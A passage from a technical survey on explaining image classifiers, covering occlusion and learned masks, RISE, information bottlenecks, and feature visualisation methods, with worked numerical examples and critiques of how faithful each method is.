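If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the weight is 0.25. The final heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps for all the concepts of that class.

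On ImageNet with ResNet50, ConEx scored 59.1 for insertion and 8.5 for deletion, where lower is better. The best competing method scored 58.0 and 9.5, and Grad-CAM scored 54.8 and 12.7. When Elisha and colleagues built the vectors as Visual-TCAV does, insertion fell to 57.0 and deletion rose to 10.6. In a study with 58 people, participants matched a highlighted concept to the correct one of five explanations 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% for an earlier method that clusters image segments.

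ConEx's lead over the best competitor is small, and part of it may arise because ConEx weights its concepts by blanking out regions and the deletion test also removes regions. But ConEx also came first on all three measures in a separate benchmark of artificial birds with removable parts. For vision transformers, it can rank concepts for a class but cannot yet locate them.

A more serious problem is that the vocabulary excludes spurious correlations, which the classifier may depend on. Elisha and colleagues present this exclusion as an advantage. For "wolf", the language model would probably generate ears and fur, and the coverage threshold favours attributes that lie on the animal. Snow might never become a concept, and the final heatmap then could not show it as the reason for the prediction.

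## Hiding parts of the image or of its internal representation

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but removing the snow behind the husky is a large one. A more direct approach is to hide the snow, run the network again and measure how far the "wolf" score falls. The difficulties are choosing which regions to hide together and what to put in their place.

### Sliding a patch over the image

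In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion. They moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and "tennis ball" became the most probable class. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map of the last convolutional layer responded to the lettering, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. A strongly active feature map therefore does not always matter most to the decision.

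Occlusion needs no gradient, but moving a 64 × 64 square across a 224 × 224 image in steps of 8 pixels takes 441 forward passes.

Occlusion's main weakness is that it misses redundant evidence. For example, snow on the ground and snow on the trees may each be enough for the classifier to predict "wolf". If they provide evidence a and b, the score might be max(a, b) with a = b = 1. Hiding either region alone leaves the score at 1, while hiding both lowers it to 0. Occlusion therefore gives each region an importance of zero, although the score depends only on these two regions. If the score is instead min(a, b), occlusion overcounts their importance. Hiding either region lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the two drops add up to 2.

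Testing combinations of regions would reveal both patterns, but an image with 64 regions has 2,016 pairs and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ subsets. The other methods in this section therefore need a way to choose which combinations to test.

### Learning what to hide

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, use gradient descent to find the region. They give each pixel a mask value m, which is 1 if the pixel stays and 0 if a filling replaces it:

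x̂ = m × x + (1 − m) × filling

They then look for the mask that minimises

λ × (sum of 1 − m over all pixels) + f(x̂)

where f is the probability of the class. The first term is a charge for the area removed, and the second is what remains of the prediction. The best mask removes as little as possible while making the class hard to recognise.

In the max(a, b) example with λ = 0.1, the objective is 1 when nothing is hidden, 1.1 when one region is hidden and 0.2 when both are hidden. The best mask hides both regions, which occlusion would have missed. Gradient descent can find this mask because each step lowers whichever region's value is larger, so the two fall together.

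If masked pixels are replaced with black (zero), the derivative of f with respect to the mask at m = 1 is x × ∂f/∂x, which is gradient times input. If learning started from the intact photograph, the first step would therefore use the gradient-times-input map, and later steps would recompute the gradient at each partly masked image. Fong and Vedaldi instead start with a mask that hides a central disc just large enough to suppress the class almost completely, and take 300 steps.

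Gradient descent can also find a mask that lowers the class probability without hiding the evidence. In one photograph, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it drew sharp marks in the sky instead of hiding the pole. Such masks work in much the same way as adversarial images.

To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi learn a coarse mask of 28 × 28 values and enlarge it smoothly. They shift the image by a few random pixels at each step, so that the mask cannot depend on exact alignment. They also add a smoothness penalty, the sum of the cubed absolute differences between neighbouring mask values. For a row of four pixels, the mask 1, 0, 1, 0 has a penalty of 3, while 1, 1, 0, 0 has a penalty of 1 and 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 has a penalty of 0.25. All three masks remove the same amount, but the penalty is lower for compact regions with soft edges.

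When the network classified an image of a plate of food as "chocolate sauce", the learned mask covered the spoon instead of the jar of sauce. Hiding each object by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more, and the training images for this class seemed to contain more spoons than jars. In a photograph of a truck, contrastive excitation backprop highlighted the rear bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the truck's probability from 0.717 to 0.850, which is good evidence that the map was wrong.

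One can also search for the smallest part of the image that preserves the prediction, by minimising λ × (sum of m) − f(x̂). In the max(a, b) example, this keeps only one region, because adding the second would increase the area without raising the score. A region missing from a preservation mask may therefore be just as good evidence as the region shown. For min(a, b), preservation keeps both regions, while deletion needs to hide only one. *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) reports that deletion masks generally mark fewer pixels than preservation masks, because destroying the evidence for a class takes fewer pixels than maintaining it.

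### Masks with a fixed area

The choice of λ can change the explanation even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose that keeping 5% of a photograph gives a class score of 6, and keeping 20% gives 9. If the penalty is 0.1 per percentage point kept, the 20% mask has the higher total, 7 against 5.5. If the penalty is 0.3, the 5% mask has the higher total, 4.5 against 3.

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, avoid this choice by fixing the mask's area first. For each of six sizes, from 5% to 80% of the image, they find the mask that gives the highest class score when everything outside it is blurred. The extremal perturbation is the smallest of these masks that scores at least as high as the full photograph.

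To enforce the mask's area, the method sorts the mask values and penalises their squared distance from a list of zeros followed by ones. For a mask of four pixels that should keep half the image, the sorted values 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 1 are compared with 0, 0, 1 and 1, which gives a penalty of 0.14. The method also builds every mask from soft-edged discs, which removes the need for a separate smoothness penalty.

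In one photograph, about 15% of the image gave a higher "porcupine" score than the whole image. The rest may have contained evidence against the class, or the blur may have raised the score. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, enlarging the mask did not lower the score at any tested area below the extremal one.

Fong and colleagues take an extremal mask to mean that no smaller mask would preserve the score. This is true only for smooth masks and blurred surroundings, and only if the optimiser has found the best mask for each area, which gradient descent does not guarantee. The method is also slow, taking 1,600 steps per area, or 9,600 for six areas.

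### Averaging random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do not search for a best mask at all. They fill a 7 × 7 grid with random zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to the size of the photograph and shift it by a random amount. They then multiply the photograph by this mask and record the class probability f. After N masks, the importance of pixel u is

S(u) = (1 / (N × average mask value)) × sum over i of f(x × Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(u)

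*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, apart from the soft edges of the masks, this is the average prediction when the pixel is visible.

In the max(a, b) example, the score is 1 whenever the ground or the trees are visible, so S = 1 for both regions. For a pixel with no influence, S = 0.75, because at least one of the two snowy regions is visible in three out of four masks. RISE therefore highlights both regions, unlike occlusion. But because irrelevant pixels get 0.75 rather than 0, only differences within the map are meaningful.

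RISE uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so it also works when the model's internals are inaccessible. In a photograph of sheep that ResNet50 partly classified as "cow", the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. On this network, RISE had a deletion score of 0.108 (lower is better), compared with 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for a sliding patch. Some maps were noisy even with 8,000 random masks per image.

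Researchers still use RISE as a control. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares it with methods that use a network's internals. If those methods do no better than RISE, access to the internals has not made their explanations more faithful.

### Hiding channels

Masks can also be applied to a hidden layer. Fong and colleagues multiplied the feature map of each of the 528 channels in one GoogLeNet layer by a single mask value, and looked for the smallest number of channels that preserved the class score. In one example, 25 channels were enough.

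Hiding a patch of snow with a pixel mask removes both its texture and its whiteness, so the result doesn't show which of the two affected the classifier's decision. A channel mask could help if different channels respond to these properties, because one can then hide them separately. To see what the selected channels represent, Fong and colleagues synthesised an image to match the masked activations and compared it with one that matched all the activations. They also averaged the masks over all images of a class to find the channel that mattered most often.

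The hidden channels are set to zero. This is less artificial than a black square in a photograph, because ReLU channels are often zero anyway. But having 503 channels at zero at once is still unusual for the network.

### Replacing activations with noise

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, mix activations with noise instead of setting them to zero. For an activation R, the next layer receives

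Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is random noise with the mean and standard deviation that this activation normally has across images. At λ = 1 the activation passes through unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise gets through. This is an information bottleneck, and the method chooses the λ values that minimise

cross-entropy + β × information

The cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the class probability, so it is small when the network still predicts the class. The information term measures how much the distribution of Z for this image differs from pure noise. With a larger β, the method tends to replace more of the activations with noise.

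For an activation that lies r standard deviations from its mean, the information in bits is

[(λ²r² + (1 − λ)² − 1)/2 − ln(1 − λ)] / ln 2

At λ = 0 this is 0 bits. At λ = 0.5 it is 1.18 bits for an activation two standard deviations from its mean and 0.46 bits for one exactly at its mean. The value rises as more of the signal is let through, and at λ = 0.9 it is 4.9 bits for the activation two standard deviations from its mean. Adding up the values across channels gives the bits at each position of the feature map. In one photograph of monkeys, the faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree received almost none.

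The map has an absolute scale because it is measured in bits, whereas most heatmaps show only relative importance. But the number of bits also depends on β, since a smaller β lets more information through. The map therefore does not measure how much information the unaltered network uses.

The estimate is never lower than the true amount of information, so the network can reach its prediction without the regions that score zero. It can do without all of them together because the noise replaces them simultaneously. In the max(a, b) example, occlusion gives both regions zero, but the bottleneck has to let at least one through and may suppress the other. Schulz and colleagues warn that their method can discard evidence when an image contains several objects of the same class, and that the network may use a zero-scored region when there is no noise.

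On a test that removes tiles in order of importance, from both ends of the ranking, the method scored 0.585 on VGG16 and 0.573 on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM multiplied by guided backpropagation scored 0.576 and 0.577. These small differences are weak evidence, because Schulz and colleagues had tuned their own settings on this test but used the published settings for the other methods. The method had a larger lead in the share of top-ranked pixels inside the box around the object (0.620 against 0.468 on ResNet-50), but that share measures agreement with people's expectations.

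### What to put in the hole

Hiding a region means filling it with something else, and the choice of filling matters as much as the choice of baseline does for Integrated Gradients. The two-input "wolf" network, y = 3 max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), gave a score of 2.7 for ground brightness x₁ = 0.9 and coat brightness x₂ = 0.4. The table shows the effect of different fillings for the ground.

| Filling | New brightness | New score | Drop |
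|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| Blurred snow | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Generated snow | 0.85 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Generated grass | 0.4 | 0 | 2.7 |

Each drop is correct for its own comparison. Blurring the snow removes its texture but leaves it white, so blurring cannot show that this network relies on brightness. An image generator can fill the hole realistically, but it may add more snow if there is snow around the edges. The drop then depends partly on what the generator is likely to produce.

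A further problem with real classifiers is that a photograph with holes in it is unlike the images they were trained on. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier might mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon. Blurring creates fewer false edges, but a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred region contains from its surroundings. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore used a blurred background when adding pixels and a constant colour when removing them. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes another option, which is to cover the region with random pixels.

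*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels shifted predictions towards unrelated classes. In an example that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces, ResNet-50 classified a partly hidden flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. This happened whether the hidden regions were the most important, the least important or chosen at random. The crossword label is understandable because scattered black squares look like a crossword. A fall in the "flatworm" probability therefore does not prove that the hidden region contained evidence for a flatworm.

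LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, hides random regions of an image and fits a weighted sum to the resulting predictions. The same bias made LIME's explanations indistinguishable from random ones.

With a vision transformer, one can drop the tokens of the hidden patches instead of filling them in. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that this greatly reduced the bias. It does not work for ordinary convolutional networks, which need a value for every pixel.

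The filling can also change by accident. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that multiplying by a RISE mask after preprocessing sets hidden pixels to zero in the preprocessed image. If preprocessing subtracts the average colour, zero represents that colour, whereas multiplying the original photograph by the mask turns hidden pixels black. Two versions of RISE can therefore produce different maps for the same network.

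One check is to repeat the test with several fillings. Fong and Vedaldi simplified their learned masks and applied them to 5,000 images with blur, a constant colour and noise. All three fillings quickly lowered the class probability, so the masks did not depend on one filling. But all three are artificial, and agreement between them does not rule out a shared bias.

### Searching for a set of regions

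Some recent methods search directly for a set of regions sufficient for the prediction. A greedy search starts with everything hidden and repeatedly reveals the region that raises the class probability most. It can miss evidence that works only in combination. If regions a and b give a probability of 1 together but 0 separately, while region c alone gives 0.2, the search reveals c first, so the best pair it can reach scores 0.2 instead of 1.

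Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, try to give the greedy search a better starting set. They divide each image into 64 regions, and their main method, TRACE, works as follows:

1. Draw 32 random sets of eight regions and measure the class probability with only those regions visible.
2. Keep the seven best sets, and make the regions that occur in them more likely in the next draw.
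3. Repeat for five rounds and take the best set found.

This tests at most 160 of about 4.4 billion possible sets, so it may miss the best one. To rank the whole image, Gu and colleagues order the regions in the set, keep the first few that together reach 80% of the set's score, and continue with the greedy search. A second method, CoPAIR, starts from large groups of neighbouring regions and tests them individually and in pairs.

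One experiment compared the insertion scores of several starting points on 100 images, using a classifier based on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

| Starting set | Insertion (higher is better) | Forward passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.839 | 4,112 |
| Random regions, three runs | 0.825–0.827 | 3,691–3,742 |
| Continuous mask, three versions | 0.812–0.821 | 3,451–3,531 |
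| CoPAIR | 0.865 | 3,653 |
| TRACE | 0.872 | 3,733 |

A good starting point improved the ranking and saved some computation, but a poor one gave worse results than none, because the search never removes a region it has already revealed. The gain was smaller on a larger set of images with ResNet-101, where TRACE raised the insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848 but worsened the deletion score from 0.130 to 0.142. On this network, the plain gradient scored 0.466 for insertion and RISE scored 0.622, but the search has an advantage in this comparison because it directly maximises what the insertion test measures.

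The sets were not very stable. When Gu and colleagues ran TRACE with four regions instead of eight, on average fewer than two of the four were among the top four regions of the larger set. Several different sets may be about equally good, as in the max(a, b) example, or the random search may have stopped at different places. Either way, we should not treat a single compact mask as the only evidence for the prediction.

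Starting the search from a quick gradient map could save time, but Gu and colleagues did not test this. The closest comparison is the continuous mask, which they optimised for 25 steps and then converted into a fixed set of regions. Starting from those regions did worse than starting from nothing, so a map that is quick to compute is not necessarily a useful start. A gradient map also scores pixels separately, so its highest-ranked regions may not work well as a set. It might be safer to use the map only to decide which regions TRACE draws more often in the first round, since later rounds could then drop the regions that don't help.

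## Synthesising images that excite a chosen unit

A channel mask can show that 25 channels are enough to preserve a prediction, but not what each channel responds to. Activation maximisation, which Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009, investigates this by synthesising an image that strongly excites a chosen unit. This image is called a feature visualisation. The method uses the same kind of gradient as a pixel attribution map, but follows it for hundreds of steps and usually starts from noise instead of a photograph.

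### Following the gradient

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, describe the basic algorithm. For an image x and a unit with activation a(x):

1. Fill the image with random noise.
2. Run the image forward through the network, then run a backward pass from the unit to get the gradient ∂a/∂x.
3. Add a small multiple of the gradient to the image: x ← x + η × ∂a/∂x, where η is the step size.
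4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. Zhu and Cangelosi use 1,000 steps.

In the two-input "wolf" network, y = 3 max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5), suppose the random start has ground brightness x₁ = 0.6 and coat brightness x₂ = 0.5. The score is 0.6 and the gradient is (6, −3). With a step size of 0.05, the first step gives (0.9, 0.35), with a score of 2.85. After three more steps, with brightness limited to the range from 0 to 1, the image has white ground and a black coat, (1, 0), and the score reaches its maximum of 4.5. The image contains both cues that the network uses but does not show that the ground counts twice as much as the coat.

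The target can also be a whole channel, a class score or a concept direction. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) found that maximising a class score gave better images than maximising a class probability. This may be because a probability also depends on the other classes' scores, or because the softmax is harder to optimise through.

### Why the result looks like noise

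In a real network, the basic algorithm usually produces fine patterns that look meaningless but excite the unit strongly. One reason is the number of pixels. Suppose the derivatives of a class score have an average absolute value of 0.01. Changing each of the 150,528 pixel values by 1/255 of its range, in whichever direction raises the score, adds about 5.9 to the score. Each change is too small to see, but together they can raise the score more than a whole object would.

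An adversarial perturbation relies on the same effect. It is a change to a photograph, usually too small for people to notice, that an attacker computes from the gradient to alter the prediction. Activation maximisation does not have to stay close to a photograph, so the patterns can grow until they fill the image.

The network's layout also contributes. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, its neighbouring positions overlap on every second pixel, so with equal weights the gradient along a row alternates between 2 and 1. Pooling produces such checkerboards too. Olah and colleagues think these patterns are an important part of the cause, but they say that nobody fully understands it.

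Zhu and Cangelosi cite evidence that networks can classify well using fine features that people do not recognise. A method that removes the noisy patterns might therefore remove something the network uses on real photographs.

### Blur, jitter and frequencies

Olah and colleagues order the remedies by how strongly they constrain the image. Having no constraint produces an adversarial pattern. The strongest constraint is to select only from existing photographs that excite the unit, but these also contain whatever happens to occur alongside the feature.

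Blurring the image after each step makes neighbouring pixels more similar, as does a penalty on the differences between them, called total variation. Both remove noise, but they also weaken real edges and fine textures. A bilateral filter, which blurs less across strong edges, reduces this damage.

Jitter shifts the image a few pixels in a random direction before each step, often with a small rotation or change of scale. The pattern therefore has to excite the unit in slightly different positions. For example, a unit might multiply four neighbouring pixels by 1, −1, 1 and −1 and add the results. The pattern 1, 0, 1, 0 gives 2, but after a shift of one pixel it becomes 0, 1, 0, 1 and gives −2. The average is zero, so gradient ascent with random shifts does not build up this pattern.

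A third remedy is to adjust the waves that make up the image rather than its pixels. A Fourier transform writes the image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that form large shapes to narrow ones that form fine detail. Each wave has strength w × z, where z is the number the algorithm adjusts and w is a fixed weight that is larger for broad waves. If the activation's derivative with respect to the wave's strength is g, one step with step size η changes z by ηwg and the strength by ηw²g. With w = 10 for a broad wave and w = 1 for a narrow one, the broad wave grows 100 times as fast for the same g. The weights change the route of the search but not the location of the maxima, so fine detail can still form if the gradient keeps pointing towards it.

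Zhu and Cangelosi combined the Fourier method with jitter, scaling and rotation on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. For "ladybug", all four produced red and black spots. The picture from MobileNet, a small convolutional network, repeated the insect many times, while the transformer's was more diffuse. Across MobileNet's hidden layers, the pictures changed from edges to repeating textures and then to shapes like fur and eyes. They described the pictures by eye and did not test whether the units respond to the same things in photographs.

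### MACO: a fixed amplitude spectrum

The Fourier method works poorly on many newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, found that the method's pictures for a vision transformer contained far more fine detail than photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

Their method, MACO, takes the amount of each frequency out of the optimiser's control. A wave r cos(kt + φ) has an amplitude r, which sets the contrast of its stripes, and a phase φ, which sets their position. MACO fixes every amplitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and adjusts only the phases:

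φ ← φ + η × ∂a/∂φ

The phases determine where waves line up to form edges, and people recognise objects mainly from phase. MACO also adds random noise to the image and crops it at each step, but needs no separate penalty for unrealistic images.

Fel and colleagues tested the pictures on six other classifiers. For pictures made from a ResNet, these classifiers predicted the intended class 82% to 97% of the time with MACO and 20% to 64% with the Fourier method. On a vision transformer, removing the crops, the noise and a mask that hides unimportant areas raised the class score from 5.12 to 11.7, but it also moved the pictures further from real photographs of the class.

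Fixing the spectrum can also hide a fault in the classifier. If the classifier relies on an unusually strong, fine mesh in the background, an image with average amplitudes may not show that mesh. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that revealing a spurious feature may require an image with an unnatural spectrum.

### VITAL: the statistics of real photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the synthetic image to reference images instead of maximising the activation. The reference images are either photographs of a class or image patches that strongly excite a hidden unit. The method records their activations in several layers, then adjusts the synthetic image until each channel has a similar distribution of activations.

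VITAL compares two distributions by sorting them. Suppose a channel has the activations 9, 1, 8 and 7 at four positions of the synthetic image, while the reference values are 0, 1, 2 and 6. The method pairs the values by rank, largest with largest, which gives the targets 6, 0, 2 and 1. The average squared difference is 20.5, and its gradient shows how to change the pixels. The three high activations might come from the same dog's face drawn three times. Matching a reference with only one high value discourages such repetition. The comparison ignores where the activations occur, which may help explain why VITAL has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

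For hidden units, VITAL multiplies each activation by its relevance to the target unit, which it computes with layer-wise relevance propagation. For example, grass may excite many channels in photographs of birds, but those activations should have little relevance to a unit that detects beaks.

Görgün and colleagues measured how often CLIP, which was not used to make the images, assigned them to the intended class. For ResNet50, CLIP classified 66.6% of VITAL's images as intended, 12.9% of MACO's and 6.7% of the Fourier method's, compared with 69.1% of real photographs. For one large vision transformer, the rates were 68.2% for VITAL and 3.9% for MACO. People also found VITAL's images easier to name.

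These results establish that the pictures are recognisable, but not that they show what the classifier's decision depends on. If every reference photograph of a wolf contains snow and the network encodes snow, matching the activations will tend to produce snow whether or not the "wolf" score depends on it. The relevance weights can reduce this problem only to the extent that they are faithful. Görgün and colleagues criticise visualisations made with an image generator because nobody can tell which details come from the generator. A milder version of this objection applies to VITAL's reference images.

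### Starting from a photograph

A visualisation that starts from noise gives a general picture of a unit, which may not explain why one particular photograph excited it. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) starts from the photograph x₀ and exaggerates whatever excites the unit, by maximising

a(τ(x)) − λ × ‖f(τ(x)) − f(τ(x₀))‖

where τ is a random crop with added noise, f gives the activations of an early layer and ‖·‖ is the length of the difference. The second term keeps the early activations close to those of the original photograph. With λ = 0, invented shapes spread across the image, and with a very large λ almost nothing changes. The choice of layer matters as well: comparing pixels leads to faint patterns everywhere, while comparing activations in a very deep layer leads to distortions.

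In one example, a classifier labelled a photograph of a barber shop as a truck. Accentuating "truck" turned the folds of a curtain into the side of a truck, which may explain the mistake. PullbackAscent also starts from a photograph, but it changes the backward pass instead of adding a penalty.

The method can also draw things that were never in the image. When the researchers accentuated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana, parts of a bus appeared, although the iguana had strongly inhibited that class. They therefore display the changes through an attribution map, scaled against many other photographs so that it can be almost blank. The map's faults then carry over to the explanation. An unchanged area is also ambiguous, because it may be irrelevant or may already excite the unit as much as possible.

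### Classifiers trained against adversarial changes

The remedies so far leave the classifier alone. Adversarial training changes the classifier itself. At each training step, a program searches for the small perturbation δ that most increases the error on an image, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the perturbed image:

minimise over the weights: average of [maximum over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of error(x + δ)]

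The gradients of the resulting networks often look much more like objects, with clear outlines and less scattered noise. Fel and colleagues note that fine noise patterns are also rarer in visualisations of these networks.

A linear score shows part of the reason. If an attacker can change each pixel by up to ε, the worst perturbation lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose one cue is a single pixel that differs by 1 between two classes and has a weight of 1. Another cue spreads over 100 pixels, each of which differs by 0.05 and has a weight of 0.2. Both cues contribute 1 to the score. With ε = 0.1, the attacker can remove 0.1 from the first cue's contribution but 2 from the second's, twice what it contributed. Adversarial training therefore favours strong, concentrated cues, which people can also see more easily.

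This explains why the maps are less noisy, but not why they show whole objects. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) cites two further findings. In experiments on small images, Etmann and colleagues linked robustness to closer alignment between the gradient and the image. Zhang and Zhu found that robust networks rely more on shape, which could give their maps more structure. The explanations are compatible, but they don't fully explain the maps of large networks.

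Bhusal and colleagues then measured how adversarial training affects the maps. They also tried adding a smoothing block after the network's first block. The smoothing block blurs each feature map, mixes the blurred maps and adds the result to the originals. They reasoned that a gradient changes less between similar images if the network's function has less curvature. They compared the three kinds of training on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and ImageNette. The last three columns are for plain gradient maps. Concentration is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the attribution. Output instability measures how much the map changes relative to the change in the class scores, so lower is better. Faithfulness is a pixel-removal score, and higher is better.

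| Dataset and training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Concentration | Output instability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| Fashion-MNIST, adversarial with smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
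| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial with smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| ImageNette, adversarial with smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

Adversarial training made the maps more concentrated but less stable relative to the output. Smoothing recovered some of that stability, though the ordinary networks were still the most stable on all three datasets. Smoothing also made plain gradients slightly more faithful on the first two datasets, and more clearly so on ImageNette, but the faithfulness of Integrated Gradients on Fashion-MNIST fell from 0.31 to 0.28. The 65 graduate students who rated the maps preferred those from the smoothed networks, which is evidence of plausibility.

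On ImageNette, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 25.5 percentage points and smoothing lowered it by another 4.2, while concentration barely improved. A network that is wrong that much more often is a different classifier, so its gradient explains its own decisions. The gradient might indicate what an ordinary classifier relies on, but adversarial training suppresses the weak, spread-out cues that the ordinary one may be using. Finding out whether it uses them requires testing the ordinary classifier itself.

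### Comparing the path with that of a photograph

A visualisation and a photograph can excite a "cat" unit for different reasons. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this by comparing the activations in earlier layers. If a visualisation shows what the network detects in cats, it should excite many of the same units as photographs of cats do.

They visualised ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes in Inception-V1, using the method of Olah and colleagues, with ten pictures per class. For each layer, they ranked the activations from lowest to highest and computed the correlation ρ between the ranks for two images. They then put the result on a scale with two reference points:

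similarity = (ρ of visualisation and photograph − ρ of different classes) / (ρ of same class − ρ of different classes)

The average similarity is thus 1 for two photographs of the same class and 0 for two photographs of different classes. If the correlation is 0.21 for the visualisation, 0.20 for different classes and 0.30 for the same class, the similarity is 0.1.

The similarity was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers, which means that activations for a visualised cat resembled those for photographs of cats no more than activations for a photograph of a pizza would. Similarity rose only in the last third. Some difference in early layers would be harmless, since a drawing can have unusual colours and textures, but the difference extended to middle layers that respond to parts of objects.

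Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from two other datasets, one of which contains no ImageNet classes, to test whether any unfamiliar image would also fail. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these datasets had activations much more similar to one another than the visualisations' activations were to those of ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset is therefore not enough to explain the result, although the visualisations may simply differ from ImageNet photographs much more than either dataset does.

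*Feature Accentuation* reports that its images pass a version of this test. Their activations were more similar to those of photographs of the class than the photographs' activations were to one another. But the method starts from a photograph and directly penalises changes to its early activations, so some of this similarity is due to the method's design.

A visualisation that passes can also mislead. Suppose a unit responds only to grass, and its visualisation is a realistic cow on grass. The picture would pass, but it would wrongly suggest that the unit detects cows. Geirhos and colleagues also deliberately altered a model so that its visualisations were misleading, while its ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

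### What a maximum leaves open

Even a perfect optimiser would find only the image with the highest activation. Geirhos and colleagues proved how little this helps to predict the activation for other images, even for a person who also knows the image with the lowest activation and the values of both activations. Guessing the midpoint of the two values is never wrong by more than half the range between them. For neural networks in general, no way of predicting from the visualisation can guarantee a smaller error.

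Two simple "wolf" scores show the problem. Let x₁ be the brightness of the ground and x₂ the brightness of the coat, both between 0 and 1:

A = 0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂)
B = 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂)

Both classifiers output a maximum of 1 for a black animal on white ground and a minimum of 0 for a white animal on black ground, so their visualisations are identical. For a white animal on white ground, A outputs 0.9 and B outputs 0.1. A relies mostly on the background and B mostly on the animal, a difference that someone investigating the husky would need to know about.

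Assumptions about the function help only if they are very strong:

| What one knows about the function | What its best and worst images guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| It is piecewise linear, or never reverses direction as inputs rise | Nothing better than the halfway guess |
| It is convex (it curves only upwards) | The error can still be a quarter of the range |
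| It has a known limit on its steepness | Whether a new value is nearer the top or the bottom, if the limit is small enough |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No accurate prediction in general |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Exact prediction |
| It is constant | Exact prediction |

Penalising the size of the input can help when the function is linear. Maximising w · x − λ‖x‖² gives x = w/(2λ), which is proportional to the weights, so A and B would produce visibly different pictures. This improvement relies on knowing that the function is linear, which is not true of a deep network.

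The theorem concerns the worst case. For every function that a person predicts correctly, another function has the same visualisation and would mislead them, but the proof does not show how often training produces misleading functions. The counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. Geirhos and colleagues also looked for a link between linearity and ease of interpretation in 84 units of Inception-V1. Units whose gradient turned less in the first steps of the ascent were somewhat easier for people to interpret (a rank correlation of −0.36 with the angle). A second measure of linearity, based on the whole path, showed no relation.

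### A source of hypotheses

The best defence of feature visualisation is that it suggests what to look for in a unit. Photographs that excite the unit also contain things that merely accompany its feature, and Olah and colleagues argue that optimisation can separate the two. The path test weakens this argument, because a synthetic image may excite the unit through paths in the network that photographs never use. The image can still lead to a correct guess about what the unit detects, but researchers need to check that guess.

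Olah and colleagues made such a check on a hidden unit whose first picture suggested the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. They then synthesised several pictures at once, penalising similarity between them. Some had no eyes, so the unit seemed to respond to the texture of fur. The photographs that most excited the unit broadly supported this, and one showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. For another unit, the varied pictures showed cats, foxes and cars, which a single picture could easily have missed.

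Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations for exploration rather than confirmation, and always together with real images. The photographs that excite a unit most are not enough, because they too show only the top of its activation range. If a visualisation of "wolf" is full of white ground, the classifier may be responding to snow rather than to the animal. Photographs of wolves on grass and huskies on snow are useful here, because the two explanations predict different scores for them.

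## Editing an image with a diffusion model until the predicted class changes

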